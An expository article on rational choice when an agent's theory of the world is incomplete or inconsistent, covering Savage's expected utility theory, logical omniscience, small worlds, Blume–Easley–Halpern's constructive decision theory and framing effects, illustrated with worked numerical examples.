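# Rational choice when an agent's theory of the world is incomplete or inconsistent

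## Theories, states and expected utility

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices should fit with its beliefs and desires. Frank Ramsey sketched its standard form, expected utility theory, in 1926, and the statistician Leonard Savage published the version economists know best in 1954. In this theory, an agent should list the ways the world might be, weight each by how likely it is, and choose the option that does best on average.

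Expected utility theory requires a list of states, each describing one way the world might be, in all relevant detail and without contradiction. No actual person or firm has such a list. People know the axioms of arithmetic but don't know most of the theorems. They hold beliefs that turn out to contradict each other, and they sign contracts without considering the event that later ruins them. Rational choice under an incomplete or inconsistent theory of the world is the problem of saying what such agents should do, or modelling what they actually do. Economists have studied it under the names of bounded rationality and unforeseen contingencies, and logicians and philosophers mostly under the name of logical omniscience.

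### Theories and the states they leave open

In logic, a theory is a set of sentences. An agent's theory of the world is the set of sentences the agent takes to be true of its environment. A theory is *consistent* if no sentence and its negation both follow from it. It is *complete* if, for every sentence in its language, either the sentence or its negation follows from it. It is *deductively closed* if it contains every sentence that follows from it.

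A small language shows that a theory can have some of these properties without the others. Let p be "the egg is rotten" and q be "one rotten egg spoils an omelette", and let the language contain p, q and every sentence built from them with "not", "and" and "or". The theory {p} is consistent but incomplete, because it implies neither q nor "not q". It is also not closed, because it implies "p or q" but does not contain it. The theory {p, q} is complete, since the truth of every longer sentence depends only on p and q. Adding all its consequences gives a maximally consistent set, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* entry defines as a consistent set that would become inconsistent if one added any sentence it lacks.

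The *states* of this language are its four maximally consistent sets of sentences, which extend {p, q}, {p, not-q}, {not-p, q} and {not-p, not-q}. Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, gives the usual reading of a state as a complete, consistent description of a way the world might be, and also constructs states as maximally consistent sets. Every theory in the language leaves some of the four states open and rules out the rest.

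| Theory | States it leaves open |
|---|---|
| no sentences at all | all four |
| {p or q} | three |
| {p} | two |
| {p, q} | one |
| {p, not-p} | none |

Any consistent theory is contained in at least one state. To prove this result, known as the Lindenbaum lemma, one lists the sentences of the language and goes through them in order, adding each to the theory if it stays consistent. Starting from {p}, this procedure ends in either the state with q or the state with not-q, depending on the order of the list. One can therefore replace a consistent theory with the set of states it leaves open without loss, because a sentence follows from the theory exactly when it is true in all of those states. Decision theorists make this replacement with almost no comment.

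An inconsistent theory can't be swapped for a state, because no state fits it. In classical logic, every sentence also follows from a contradiction. Suppose a theory implies both p and not-p, and let r be any sentence. Adding not-r to the theory still leaves a contradiction, so r follows by reductio. An agent that reasoned classically from such a theory could prove both that it ought to break the egg and that it ought not to.

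Incompleteness is a milder problem than inconsistency and much harder to avoid. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent theory is incomplete if it contains enough arithmetic and a mechanical procedure could list its axioms. More observation will not always fill the gaps in a theory stated in a rich language.

### Savage's scheme

In *Foundations of Statistics* (second edition, 1972; first published 1954), Savage starts from a person who is uncertain about some object, which he calls the world. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant, and an event is a set of states. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person, and an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. Two acts with the same consequence in every state count as one act.

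In Savage's example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and must either use a sixth, still in its shell, in the same omelette or waste it. The table gives Savage's acts and consequences. The utilities in brackets, which measure how much the cook wants each consequence, are made up.

| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette (10) | no omelette, five good eggs lost (0) |
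| break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash (9) | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash (7) |
| throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg lost (7) | five-egg omelette (8) |

The *expected utility* of an act is the average of its utilities over the states, weighted by their probabilities. For an act f, with P for probability, u for utility and f(s) for the consequence of f in state s:

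U(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s)), summed over all states s.

Suppose the cook thinks the egg has a 0.8 probability of being good. The expected utility is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.0 for the bowl, 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 7 = 8.6 for the saucer, and 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 8 = 7.2 for throwing the egg away, so the cook should use the saucer. The bowl and the saucer are equal at a probability of 0.875, and above that the bowl is better. At 0.9, for example, the bowl has an expected utility of 9.0 and the saucer 8.8. If the probability is below one third, the cook should throw the egg away.

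Savage derived these numbers from the agent's preferences among acts, assuming only that the preferences obey certain axioms. One axiom requires an ordering: the agent can compare any two acts, and the comparisons do not run in a circle. Another, the sure-thing principle, requires an agent comparing two acts to disregard any state in which they have the same consequence. If the preferences satisfy the axioms, there is exactly one probability function, and a utility function that is fixed once one has chosen a zero and a unit, such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry sets out the six main axioms and this result, which is the best-known representation theorem.

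An agent's preferences can determine the probabilities they assign to events. For example, a cook who would rather stake a prize on the egg being good than stake the same prize on a fair coin landing heads must think the egg is more than 50% likely to be good. To derive probabilities this way in general, Savage needs preferences over every function from states to consequences. Some of these functions make no sense as actions, such as one that produces a perfect six-egg omelette even in the state where the sixth egg is rotten.

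Savage offered the axioms mainly as a norm, which he could use "to police my own decisions for consistency". He thought they predicted people's behavior only crudely, though they could be useful for this in limited domains. A model can predict choices that nobody makes or prescribe choices that nobody could make, and correcting these faults may require relaxing the axioms in different ways.

### What consistent states demand

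Requiring states to be consistent means that an agent who knows the axioms of some branch of mathematics also knows every theorem that follows from them, however long the proof. Here, an agent *knows* a sentence if it is true in every state the agent considers possible. Suppose the agent knows the axioms, and let T be any theorem that follows from them. Each state is complete, so it contains either T or its negation. A state containing the negation would be inconsistent, because it would also contain the axioms, which imply T. Every state therefore contains T, so the agent knows T.

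Philosophers call this property logical omniscience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* entry defines it as the property that whenever an agent knows all the sentences in a set, and A follows logically from the set, the agent knows A. Because the set can be empty, the agent also knows every logical truth. Jaakko Hintikka, who wrote the founding book on the logic of knowledge in 1962, saw at once that this was a problem, because a person may know p and fail to see that p implies q. His first answer was, in effect, that the logic describes what is implicit in a person's knowledge. That answer seems reasonable for checking what a body of knowledge implies, but of little use for predicting how someone will bet.

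Lipman equates logical omniscience with the requirement that states be consistent, which is right provided that states must also be complete. The argument above used completeness at the step where each state had to contain T or its negation. A state that contained neither could still be consistent, and an agent with such states could fail to believe the theorem without considering its negation possible.

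Savage knew that his theory left no room for uncertainty about what follows by logic. He lists the full decimal expansion of π among the things a person might be uncertain about, but calls the example a little anomalous because a person could work out any digit by logic alone. Suppose a bet pays $200 if the 10,000th digit of π is odd. The digit is the same in every consistent state, so in Savage's theory the bet is a constant act, worth either a sure $200 or a sure nothing. A bettor who has not computed the digit will probably treat the bet like a coin toss and value it somewhere in between, but no assignment of probabilities to consistent states yields that value. In 1967, in a passage that Lipman reprints, Savage asked whether one could improve the theory on this point or whether the attempt would end in paradox, "as I am inclined to believe but am unable to demonstrate". The best-known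 repair adds impossible states, which are logically inconsistent and represent what the agent wrongly takes to be possible.

### What complete states demand

The definition of an act requires states to be complete. If an act is a function from states to consequences, each state must fix one consequence for each act. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, interpret the completeness of a state in Savage's model to mean that the agent knows exactly what consequence any action would have in that state. The agent may have no idea whether the egg is rotten, but it must know what would happen if it broke a rotten egg into the bowl.

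This sense of "complete" applies to states. It agrees with the logician's sense as long as the language can describe the consequences of acts, because a description that determines whether each sentence is true then also determines what each act would lead to.

Savage considered the objection that people often do not know this much. A cook might be unsure, for example, whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette. He replied that the states can be split further. The egg is either good or rotten, and one rotten egg either would or would not spoil the omelette, which makes four states, the same four that p and q generate. In each of them, using the bowl has a definite consequence. He thought it obvious that this would work in general.

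Splitting the states works whenever the agent can put the missing question into words. A cook who has never wondered whether a rotten egg spoils an omelette cannot do this. Her model has one state called "rotten", in which breaking the egg into the bowl has no single consequence. The term u(f(s)) therefore has no value for that state, and she cannot calculate the expected utility, whatever probability she gives to the egg being rotten. This is the simplest case of unawareness, which means not having a possibility in mind at all. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson count an agent as aware of a possibility only if she could factor it into a decision without further evidence or reflection.

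Savage's scheme is demanding even for an agent who can name every question. Taken to its limit, it requires the agent to choose a single policy now for their whole life. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and remarked that nobody can even plan a picnic or play chess that way. In practice he fell back on small worlds, which are coarse descriptions tailored to the problem, and admitted that he had no general rule for choosing them.

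### Uncertainty, incomplete theories and incomplete preferences

Several kinds of ignorance are easily confused, and the standard model handles one of them well. It uses probabilities to represent uncertainty about which state is actual. An agent whose theory leaves four states open distributes its probability over those four. Strictly speaking, the theory is incomplete, since it does not settle p or q, but the four states cover every way of settling them, and each act has a definite consequence in each state.

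The damaging kind of incompleteness is a gap in the list itself, where the agent lacks a sentence it needs or its states don't specify what some act leads to. Dekel and colleagues offer a way to distinguish this from ordinary uncertainty. Telling an agent that some event "might or might not happen" gives it no information, so this should not affect a standard agent, even one that gives the event probability zero. But it can change the decision of someone who had not thought of the event.

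Incomplete preferences are different from an incomplete theory, and the shared word causes a good deal of confusion. An agent with incomplete preferences may know exactly what each act would bring about and still be unable to rank the outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry gives the example of comparing an outcome in which two more people learn to read with one in which two more people live to sixty. Having no view on which is better is different from being indifferent, because a small bonus added to one outcome would lead an indifferent person to prefer it, but may not do so for someone who cannot compare the two.

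Savage's ordering axiom rules out such gaps. He considered letting some pairs of acts be incomparable, but guessed that this would make the theory much less powerful and little more realistic. Many later philosophers hold that rationality does not require an agent to have a preference between every two options, only that it be possible to fill in the missing preferences without violating the other axioms. The usual model gives the agent a set of probability and utility functions instead of a single pair. In this model, preferences can have gaps even when the states are as complete and consistent as Savage's. Conversely, an agent with badly incomplete states may rank every act it is offered without hesitation, on a hunch.

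### Two assumptions to relax

One can thus weaken the standard picture of a state in two ways. One can drop consistency and admit descriptions that contain a contradiction the agent has not noticed or has not been able to remove. Or one can drop completeness and admit descriptions that leave some questions open, including what an act would lead to. The choice depends on how the agent falls short. Somebody who cannot compute a digit of π has a different problem from somebody who has never heard of π, and an agent may well have both problems.

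The standard model has just one rule for changing a theory over time, called conditionalisation. When the agent learns that a proposition is true, its new probabilities should equal its old probabilities conditional on that proposition. This removes states from a fixed list and rescales the probabilities of those that remain. The rule applies only if the agent gave the proposition a positive probability beforehand, so it gives no guidance when the evidence rules out every state the agent had taken seriously. It also provides no way to add a state that was never on the list.

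## Judging whether the ideal does harm in a given problem

No cook knows every theorem of arithmetic or has thought of everything that can happen to an egg, but a model that assumes a cook who does may still predict correctly what happens to the egg. Whether a modeller should keep the assumption depends on how much it helps in the given problem and how often it leads to the wrong choice.

### What the ideal buys

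When the set of states is complete and consistent, probabilities and utilities are enough to produce a definite answer. In Savage's omelette problem, with the utilities used above, the cook breaks the egg into the saucer whenever the probability of a good egg is between one third and 0.875. Anyone watching the cook could find this prediction false. Models that relax the ideal usually have more free parameters, and a model with enough of them can fit almost any choice.

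A definite answer can also be spurious. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, calls exact predictions "incredible certitude" when they rest on assumptions nobody can defend. He would keep only the defensible assumptions and report the range of answers they allow. Suppose the cook's records show only that between 50% and 85% of such eggs are good. The saucer is best over that whole range, so the cook doesn't need a more exact figure. If the range were 70% to 95%, the cook could not tell from the records whether to use the bowl or the saucer, and a model with a single figure of 0.8 would hide this.

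The ideal also guarantees that free information is never a bad thing to have. I. J. Good published the standard proof in 1967, though Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, notes that Ramsey had anticipated it in an unpublished note and Hosiasson in a paper of 1931. Suppose an agent can either choose an act now or first see the result of a free experiment, whose possible results are e₁, e₂ and so on. Write U(a) for the expected utility of act a now, and U(a | e) for its expected utility after result e. Good's theorem is then:

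Σ P(e) · max U(a | e) ≥ max U(a),

where the sum runs over the results and each maximum over the acts. The proof takes two steps. For any act a, U(a) is the average of U(a | e) over the results. Since the agent can still choose a after seeing the result, its best option then is at least as good as a. The inequality is strict unless some single act is best after every result that has positive probability.

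Suppose the cook can put the egg in water before deciding. Good eggs sink 95% of the time and rotten ones 20% of the time, and the cook starts with a 0.8 probability that the egg is good. The egg then has a 0.8 chance of sinking. If it sinks, the probability that it is good rises to 0.95 and using the bowl is best, with an expected utility of 9.5. If it floats, the probability falls to 0.2 and throwing it away is best, at 7.8. The expected utility of testing first is 0.8 × 9.5 + 0.2 × 7.8 = 9.16, against 8.6 for using the saucer straight away. A weaker clue that could only move the probability to 0.85 or 0.7 would not raise expected utility, because the saucer would be best either way.

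Besides free information, the theorem assumes that the agent expects to conditionalise on the result and then maximise expected utility, and that its acts do not affect the probabilities of the states. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists the known failures. Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that information can do harm through other people's responses to it. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld showed in 2008 that the theorem can fail for an agent with a set of probability functions instead of one. A modeller who uses such a set to represent gaps in an agent's preferences may therefore have to give up Good's theorem.

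In the standard model, information about logic has no value because the agent already has it. Suppose the bet that pays $200 if the 10,000th digit of π is odd costs $90. A bettor who treats the digit like a coin toss expects to gain $10 by buying the bet. If they learned the digit first, they would gain $110 half the time and decline the bet the other half, for an average gain of $55. They should therefore be willing to pay up to $45 to learn the digit, while the ideal agent should pay nothing. This makes the standard model a poor tool for studying why anyone pays for a calculation.

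### Small worlds

Savage contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "cross that bridge when you come to it". His theory formalises the first, which an agent can follow only in a *small world*, an incomplete description of the world that the agent treats as complete. The full description is the *grand world*. Decision theorists also call a world *large* when the agent cannot list in advance all the possibilities that matter, as in most scientific research.

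Philosophers who disagree about much else accept that real decisions are small-world decisions, made without a complete description of the world. Causal decision theory evaluates acts by what they would bring about. *Interventionist decision theory* (2017) reports Jim Joyce's objection that David Lewis's formulation of it is inadequate because it does not apply to small-world decisions. A theory that requires a complete description of the world is of little use to anyone making such a decision.

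A payoff table from Dekel and colleagues can be used to show how a small world can lead to a bad choice. An agent with some money can buy an umbrella, save the money or invest it in Haiti, where there may be a revolution.

| Act | Revolution, wet | Revolution, dry | Peace, wet | Peace, dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| buy the umbrella | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| save the money | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| invest in Haiti | −100 | −100 | 10 | 10 |

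Suppose the agent has thought only about rain, gives it a probability of one half, and assumes that the investment pays 10. The expected utility is 5.5 for the umbrella, 4 for saving and 10 for investing, so the agent invests. If each state is then split by whether there is a revolution, which has probability r, the expected utility of investing becomes 10 − 110r. This is less than the umbrella's 5.5 once r exceeds about 4%. At 5% it is 4.5, and the agent should buy the umbrella.

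The agent could have kept its two states and still chosen well if it had valued the investment at 4.5. A coarse description does no harm when the utilities of its consequences already average over what it leaves out.

### When a small world gives the right ranking

In *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge*, Kim (2012) turns this idea into a condition he calls refinement stability. An agent refines a model by asking a further question about the world or about what may happen to the agent. Each old state becomes a set of finer states, and each old consequence becomes an act in the finer model, because exactly what happens to the agent may depend on facts the old model ignored. In the weak version of the condition, a model is detailed enough if no refinement changes the agent's ranking of its acts. The strong version also requires the old probability of each state to equal the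 total probability of the finer states that make it up, and the old utility of each consequence to equal its expected utility in the finer model.

Kim's example is Carl, who can spend a small inheritance on a trip to the Maldives or invest it in the hope of affording an expedition to Everest. Kim gives no numbers, so the ones here are made up. Suppose the Maldives trip is worth 4 to Carl and no trip is worth 0. The Everest expedition is worth 10 if he reaches the summit and 2 if he doesn't. He will reach it only in good weather, which has an even chance, so the expedition is worth 6 on average. The investment also has an even chance of paying off, so investing is worth 0.5 × 6 = 3. That is less than the 4 for the Maldives, so Carl should go there.

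Now suppose the investment is in a company that guides climbers, which does well in years of good weather. The weather is still good half the time overall, but it is good in 90% of the cases where the investment works. In those cases the trip is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, so investing is worth 4.6, and Carl should invest. The coarse model had the right probability for the investment and the right average utility for the trip, but it still gave the wrong choice.

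Kim takes the strong version to guarantee an unchanged ranking, but Carl's numbers satisfy both of its equations and the ranking still changes. The second equation should require the utility of a consequence to equal its average over the finer states within each old state where an act yields it, not just its average overall. Every act then has the same expected utility in both models. *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* gives a related general result that Savage's axioms do not make it optimal to maximise expected utility in a small world unless the gambles in different small worlds are probabilistically independent.

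Kim argues that no one can refine a model until it includes everything the agent could care about, because any description simple enough for a person to grasp will be unstable under some further refinement. He concludes that relevance depends on the agent's goal in the particular decision. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, also holds that people construct their small worlds. He sees an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy to a gambler's problem in a pure game of chance, and the analogy may or may not be convincing. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, similarly see the approach as one of several imperfect methods, to be used or not depending on the application.

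Refining one's options can at least be worth some effort. London and Mohseni extend Good's reasoning from learning about the world to describing one's options more finely. In their example, an arborist and a baker both want the same rare orange. Suppose the arborist values "divide the orange" at 6, then realizes on reflection that this could mean getting the seeds, worth 10, or the rind, worth 2. If the two are equally likely under the vague description, their average is still 6, but an arborist who can now ask for the seeds expects 10. Their theorem assumes that the agent doesn't expect reflection to raise or lower its valuation of the original option on average. It also assumes that the agent has probabilities for what reflection might reveal, which is a demanding assumption for someone who has not yet thought of the distinctions.

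### Hacking's complaint and Savage's doubt

Small worlds help with missing possibilities but not with missed logical consequences, since the digits of π are the same in a small world as in the grand one. Savage raised this difficulty himself in 1967. A person who must stake money on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He doubted that anyone could remove logical omniscience from the theory, and so allow for the cost of computation, without creating a paradox.

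The worry about paradox is reasonable. The obvious repair is to let the agent choose how much to compute by weighing the time and effort against the likely gain. Lipman describes the standard objection that such a model assumes the agent can solve a harder problem than the one it was supposed to find too hard. Deciding how much to compute also takes computation, so the agent must decide how much to compute for that decision, and so on without end.

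Ian Hacking objected in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) that the theory has no room for an ordinary kind of ignorance. Someone may know p, know that p implies q, and not know q because they have never put the two together. Hacking thought that the usual arguments for the probability axioms, such as the argument that violating them exposes a person to guaranteed betting losses, support a weaker demand that people respect the logical facts they know. This seems right for a bettor and a bookmaker who are equally ignorant of a theorem, since neither can see that a set of bets guarantees a loss.

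### The ideal as a standard to approach

A defender of the ideal can accept all of this and reply that people's mistakes in arithmetic don't refute arithmetic. On this view, a perfect reasoner is logically omniscient and has a complete list of states, and actual people should come as close to this as they can. The defence has some force, because people who find that their beliefs conflict usually do want to fix them, and a theory that allowed any inconsistency would give them no reason to.

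Kim replies that "ought" implies "can". Nobody can form a belief or a desire about a complete history of the world, so the demand for coherent attitudes to such histories has nothing to apply to. He compares it to asking someone for a consistent ranking of sounds too high for them to hear. This argument works well against demanding coherent attitudes to the grand world, but less well against demanding that a person's actual beliefs be consistent, because those beliefs exist and the person can often revise them.

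A more practical difficulty is that moving closer to the ideal in one respect can make choices worse. In the Haiti investment example, the agent has not considered a 5% chance of revolution. Suppose it has also misread the prospectus and believes that the investment pays 4 when it actually pays 10. The agent compares 4 with 5.5 and buys the umbrella, which is the right choice. If someone corrects only the misreading, the agent invests and its expected utility drops from 5.5 to 4.5. Economists call the general pattern the theory of the second best, according to which satisfying more of the conditions for an optimum need not help when another condition fails. Savage's bettor is another case, since spending $300 to compute a digit for a $200 prize brings the bettor closer to omniscience but leaves them with less money.

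So the defence may describe a perfect reasoner correctly and still not show which fault to correct first, which an agent with limited time needs to know.

### Could the repair change the choice?

A modeller can start by asking whether filling the gap, or removing the contradiction, could change the choice. In one example from Dekel and colleagues, someone choosing a route to work does not think about most of what could affect the journey, such as construction sites or ambulances. But if they have a good estimate of how long each route takes, it does not matter which of these factors they foresaw, because the estimate already includes the delays. The standard model is fine here, at least for a commuter who cares only about average time. Someone who must not miss a flight also needs to know how often each route has long delays.

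The choice of contract length depends directly on what the parties may fail to foresee, because an important advantage of short contracts is that the near future is easier to anticipate than the distant future. A model that gives unforeseen events probability zero misses this advantage, because its parties would see no cost in leaving those events out of a long contract. A standard model could fit the data on contract lengths for other reasons and still be useless for explaining this advantage.

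The same test applies to missed logical consequences, though the answer can differ between prediction and advice. Lipman imagines an agent who can take $100 or a box. The box is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1, and otherwise holds $200. Suppose it holds $200. The ideal agent takes the box. A person who gives each digit a probability of one tenth, and cares only about the average payoff, values the box at $180 and also takes it, so the ideal predicts the choice correctly. If the cash were $190, the ideal agent would still take the box, but the person would take the cash. Even in the $100 case, an adviser who does not know the digit has a reason to care about the missed consequence, because there is a one in ten chance that computing the digit would save the person from an empty box. That makes the computation worth up to $10.

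When beliefs contradict each other, one can drop each of them in turn and check whether the same act comes out best. Suppose the cook believes that the egg came from a new carton, in which 95% of the eggs are good, and also that it came from an old one, in which 60% are. Dropping the first belief favours the saucer and dropping the second favours the bowl, so the cook should find out which carton the egg came from. If only 85% of the eggs in the new carton were good, the saucer would be best either way, and the cook would not need to resolve the contradiction before choosing.

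Missing possibilities are the hardest to test, because an agent cannot include an event it has not thought of in the calculation. A modeller who knows about the event can include it. The agent can still work out how bad an omitted event would have to be to change the decision. The investment in Haiti appeared to beat the umbrella by 4.5, so an overlooked event with a 5% probability would have to reduce the investment's payoff by more than 90 to reverse the choice. If the agent knows that it cannot lose that much, and that the total probability of everything it has overlooked is unlikely to exceed 5%, it can safely invest without identifying those events.

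## Building the states from the agent's own description of the problem

When an investor chooses between "buy 100 shares of IBM" and "leave the money in the bank", somebody has to work out which states of the world matter to the choice, because real decision problems don't come with a list of them. In Savage's omelette problem, the cook works out the states. Later decision theorists have mostly let the modeller do it and assumed that the agent has the same list in mind. If the agent divides up the problem differently, the modeller may call a choice irrational when the only mistake is in the modeller's list of states.

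In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018) start instead from the words the agent uses to describe its options, and derive the states from the agent's preferences.

### Tests, choices and a theory

The agent's language contains finitely many *primitive tests*, which are yes/no questions about the world such as "is the egg rotten?", and finitely many *primitive choices*, such as "break the egg into the bowl". The agent can combine tests using "not" and "and". If t is a test and a and b are choices, then "if t then a else b" is also a choice. Since a and b may be compound, the agent can describe long contingent plans. At this stage a choice is only a string of words. It is not yet an act in Savage's sense, because there are no states or consequences for it to connect.

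The agent's theory, called AX, is a set of these tests, and it differs between people. Most people assume the sun will rise tomorrow, while Laplace considered the possibility that it won't.

Suppose a cook has two primitive tests, "the egg floats in water" and "the egg is rotten". An *atom* is a combination of answers to all the primitive tests, so two tests give four atoms, and n tests give 2ⁿ. Every choice picks out one primitive choice at each atom, as the table shows for two plans.

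| Atom | If it floats, throw it away, else use the bowl | If it is rotten, throw it away, else use the bowl |
|---|---|---|
| floats, rotten | throw away | throw away |
| floats, good | throw away | bowl |
| sinks, rotten | bowl | throw away |
| sinks, good | bowl | bowl |

A cook with an empty theory may prefer either plan. If her theory contains the sentence "the egg floats exactly when it is rotten", it rules out the two middle atoms, in which the egg floats but isn't rotten or is rotten but doesn't float. The plans agree on the two atoms that remain, so Blume and colleagues require her to be indifferent between them.

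### The cancellation axiom

Savage's sure-thing principle refers to states, so it can't be used until the states have been built. Blume and colleagues replace it with an axiom called *cancellation*, which compares two lists of choices of the same length. Suppose that at every atom the theory allows, the two lists yield the same primitive choices, each the same number of times, though perhaps in a different order. The lists are then equivalent overall whatever the world is like, so the agent should not find every choice on the first list at least as good as the choice in the same position on the second while finding at least one of them strictly better.

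Let the lists be a₁, …, aₙ and b₁, …, bₙ. If they match at every allowed atom, and aᵢ is at least as good as bᵢ for every i below n, then bₙ must be at least as good as aₙ.

Here is a small case with the single test "the egg floats":

| | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | if it floats, throw it away, else bowl | if it floats, saucer, else bowl |
| 2 | saucer | if it floats, throw it away, else saucer |

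If the egg floats, each list yields one "throw it away" and one "saucer". If it sinks, each yields one "bowl" and one "saucer". The lists match, so a cook who prefers the first plan in row 1 must find the second plan in row 2 at least as good as the first. So whether she would rather throw a floating egg away or use the saucer can't depend on what she plans to do with an egg that sinks. This expresses the idea of the sure-thing principle without referring to states.

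Cancellation also implies that preferences are transitive, as the lists a, b, c and b, c, a show. But it is stronger than transitivity and the sure-thing principle together. Suppose someone can win $10, $5 or nothing depending on whether an egg floats. They prefer "$10 if it floats, $5 if it sinks" to the same bet with the prizes swapped, and "$5 if it floats, nothing if it sinks" to its swapped version. Both preferences suggest that they think the egg is more likely to float than sink. Yet they also prefer "$10 if it sinks, nothing if it floats" to its swapped version. Blume and colleagues construct a transitive ranking that has this pattern and satisfies the sure-thing principle. Cancellation rules out the pattern because the three preferred bets and the three rejected ones offer the same prizes if the egg floats and the same prizes if it sinks.

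### What the theorem delivers

For an agent that can compare any two choices, the main representation theorem is as follows. The agent's preferences satisfy cancellation if and only if there are a set of states, a set of consequences, a probability function, a utility function and a way of reading choices as acts, such that the agent always prefers the choice with the higher expected utility. The states can simply be the atoms that the agent's theory allows. Savage's modeller supplies the states and consequences and gets probability and utility from preferences, while here preferences yield all four. (When preferences are incomplete, the theorem needs a stronger form of cancellation and a set of probability or utility functions.)

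The proof has two steps. Cancellation first yields a number v(δ, c) for each primitive choice c at each atom δ, such that the agent prefers whichever choice has the larger total over the atoms. These totals are not yet expected utilities, because v mixes up how likely an atom is with how much the agent likes the result. The second step separates the two by treating "c at δ" as a consequence in its own right. One can pick any positive probability P(δ) for each atom and set

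u(c at δ) = v(δ, c) / P(δ).

The expected utility of a choice is then the sum of P(δ) · v(δ, c) / P(δ), which is the same total as before.

We can learn very little about the agent's beliefs from the theorem, because any positive probabilities will fit the agent's preferences. Suppose the agent ranks $10 for certain first, then $10 only if the egg is good, then $10 only if it is rotten, then nothing. If $10 is worth the same with a good egg as with a rotten one, the agent must think the egg is more than 50% likely to be good. But we can also set v to 2 for $10 with a good egg, 1 for $10 with a rotten egg and 0 for nothing, and give a good egg a probability of only 0.1. Dividing each v by the probability of its state gives $10 a utility of 20 with a good egg and about 1.1 with a rotten one, which produces the same ranking. On this account, the agent is 90% sure that the egg is rotten but cares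 far more about money if it is good. Blume and colleagues accept this, and they think it makes sense to talk of beliefs and desires here only if something outside the theory justifies the choice of consequences.

The usual remedy is to fix the consequences in advance, for example as sums of money, and to assume that the agent's ranking of them doesn't depend on which tests are true. Adding lotteries with known probabilities then lets us measure the agent's beliefs. If the agent is indifferent between getting $10 if the egg is good and getting an 80% chance of $10, its probability that the egg is good is 0.8.

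When the consequences are fixed, though, the atoms may no longer be enough to serve as states. Blume and colleagues imagine an agent with no tests who prefers $50,000 to 100 shares of Google, and the shares to nothing. If the only consequences are $50,000 and nothing, a single state would make the shares exactly as good as one or the other. The model needs two states, one where Google is a good investment and one where it is a bad one. The agent has no words for this difference, so the modeller is again adding states that are not in the agent's own description.

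### The lung-cancer study

The approach is most useful when two descriptions of the same facts lead to different choices. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues (1982) asked 238 patients with chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Some people read how many patients out of 100 survive each treatment, and others read how many die.

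| | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| after treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| after one year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| after five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

Of those who read the survival figures, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% of those who read the mortality figures. Each person read only one version, but if the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 26% of people would choose surgery after reading the survival figures and radiation after reading the mortality figures.

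To model this, Blume and colleagues treat "k out of 100 live" and "k out of 100 die" as separate primitive tests, for every number k and each of the three dates. The survival figures together form one long test, t₁, and the mortality figures form another, t₂. Someone in the survival group in effect compares "if t₁ then surgery else a" with "if t₁ then radiation else a", where a is some fixed choice that drops out of the comparison. Someone in the mortality group makes the same comparison with t₂.

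Suppose the agent's theory contains the sentence "k live exactly when 100 − k die" for every k and every date. Then t₁ and t₂ are true at the same atoms, and cancellation requires the same preference in both versions. If the theory lacks these sentences, it also allows atoms where only one of the two tests is true.

The reversal can then be coherent, as some made-up values of v show. Suppose that the treatments tie over the atoms where both tests are true, surgery is ahead by 2 over those where only t₁ is true, and radiation is ahead by 2 over those where only t₂ is true. This agent prefers surgery given t₁ and radiation given t₂. It still satisfies cancellation, because any agent that ranks choices by such totals does, so by the theorem it can be described as maximising expected utility.

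On this account, framing effects are evidence about the agent's theory of the world, though economists often take them as evidence against expected utility theory. If the agent's theory is missing a sentence, an adviser can supply it. The same explanation works for an insurance study by Johnson and colleagues, which Blume and colleagues also discuss. People in that study would pay more for a policy covering hospital stays due to "any disease or accident" than for one covering stays for "any reason". Their theory seems to lack the sentence that a stay due to disease or accident is a stay for some reason.

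### Is the sentence really missing?

Tversky and Kahneman report in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* that the effect was no smaller for experienced physicians, or for business students with statistical training, than for patients. Nearly all of them would presumably have agreed with the missing sentence, that 90 survivors out of 100 means 10 deaths, if someone had asked. So AX has to be the part of the agent's knowledge that actually enters into the choice, rather than everything the agent would assent to, and that part is harder to find out independently.

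The missing sentence also doesn't explain why the mortality figures favour radiation, since a theory without it would allow the opposite reversal just as easily. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero seems like a bigger improvement than raising the chance of survival from 90% to 100%. A person might also know that the descriptions are equivalent and still care which one they hear. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) covers models of this kind, in which utility depends directly on the language.

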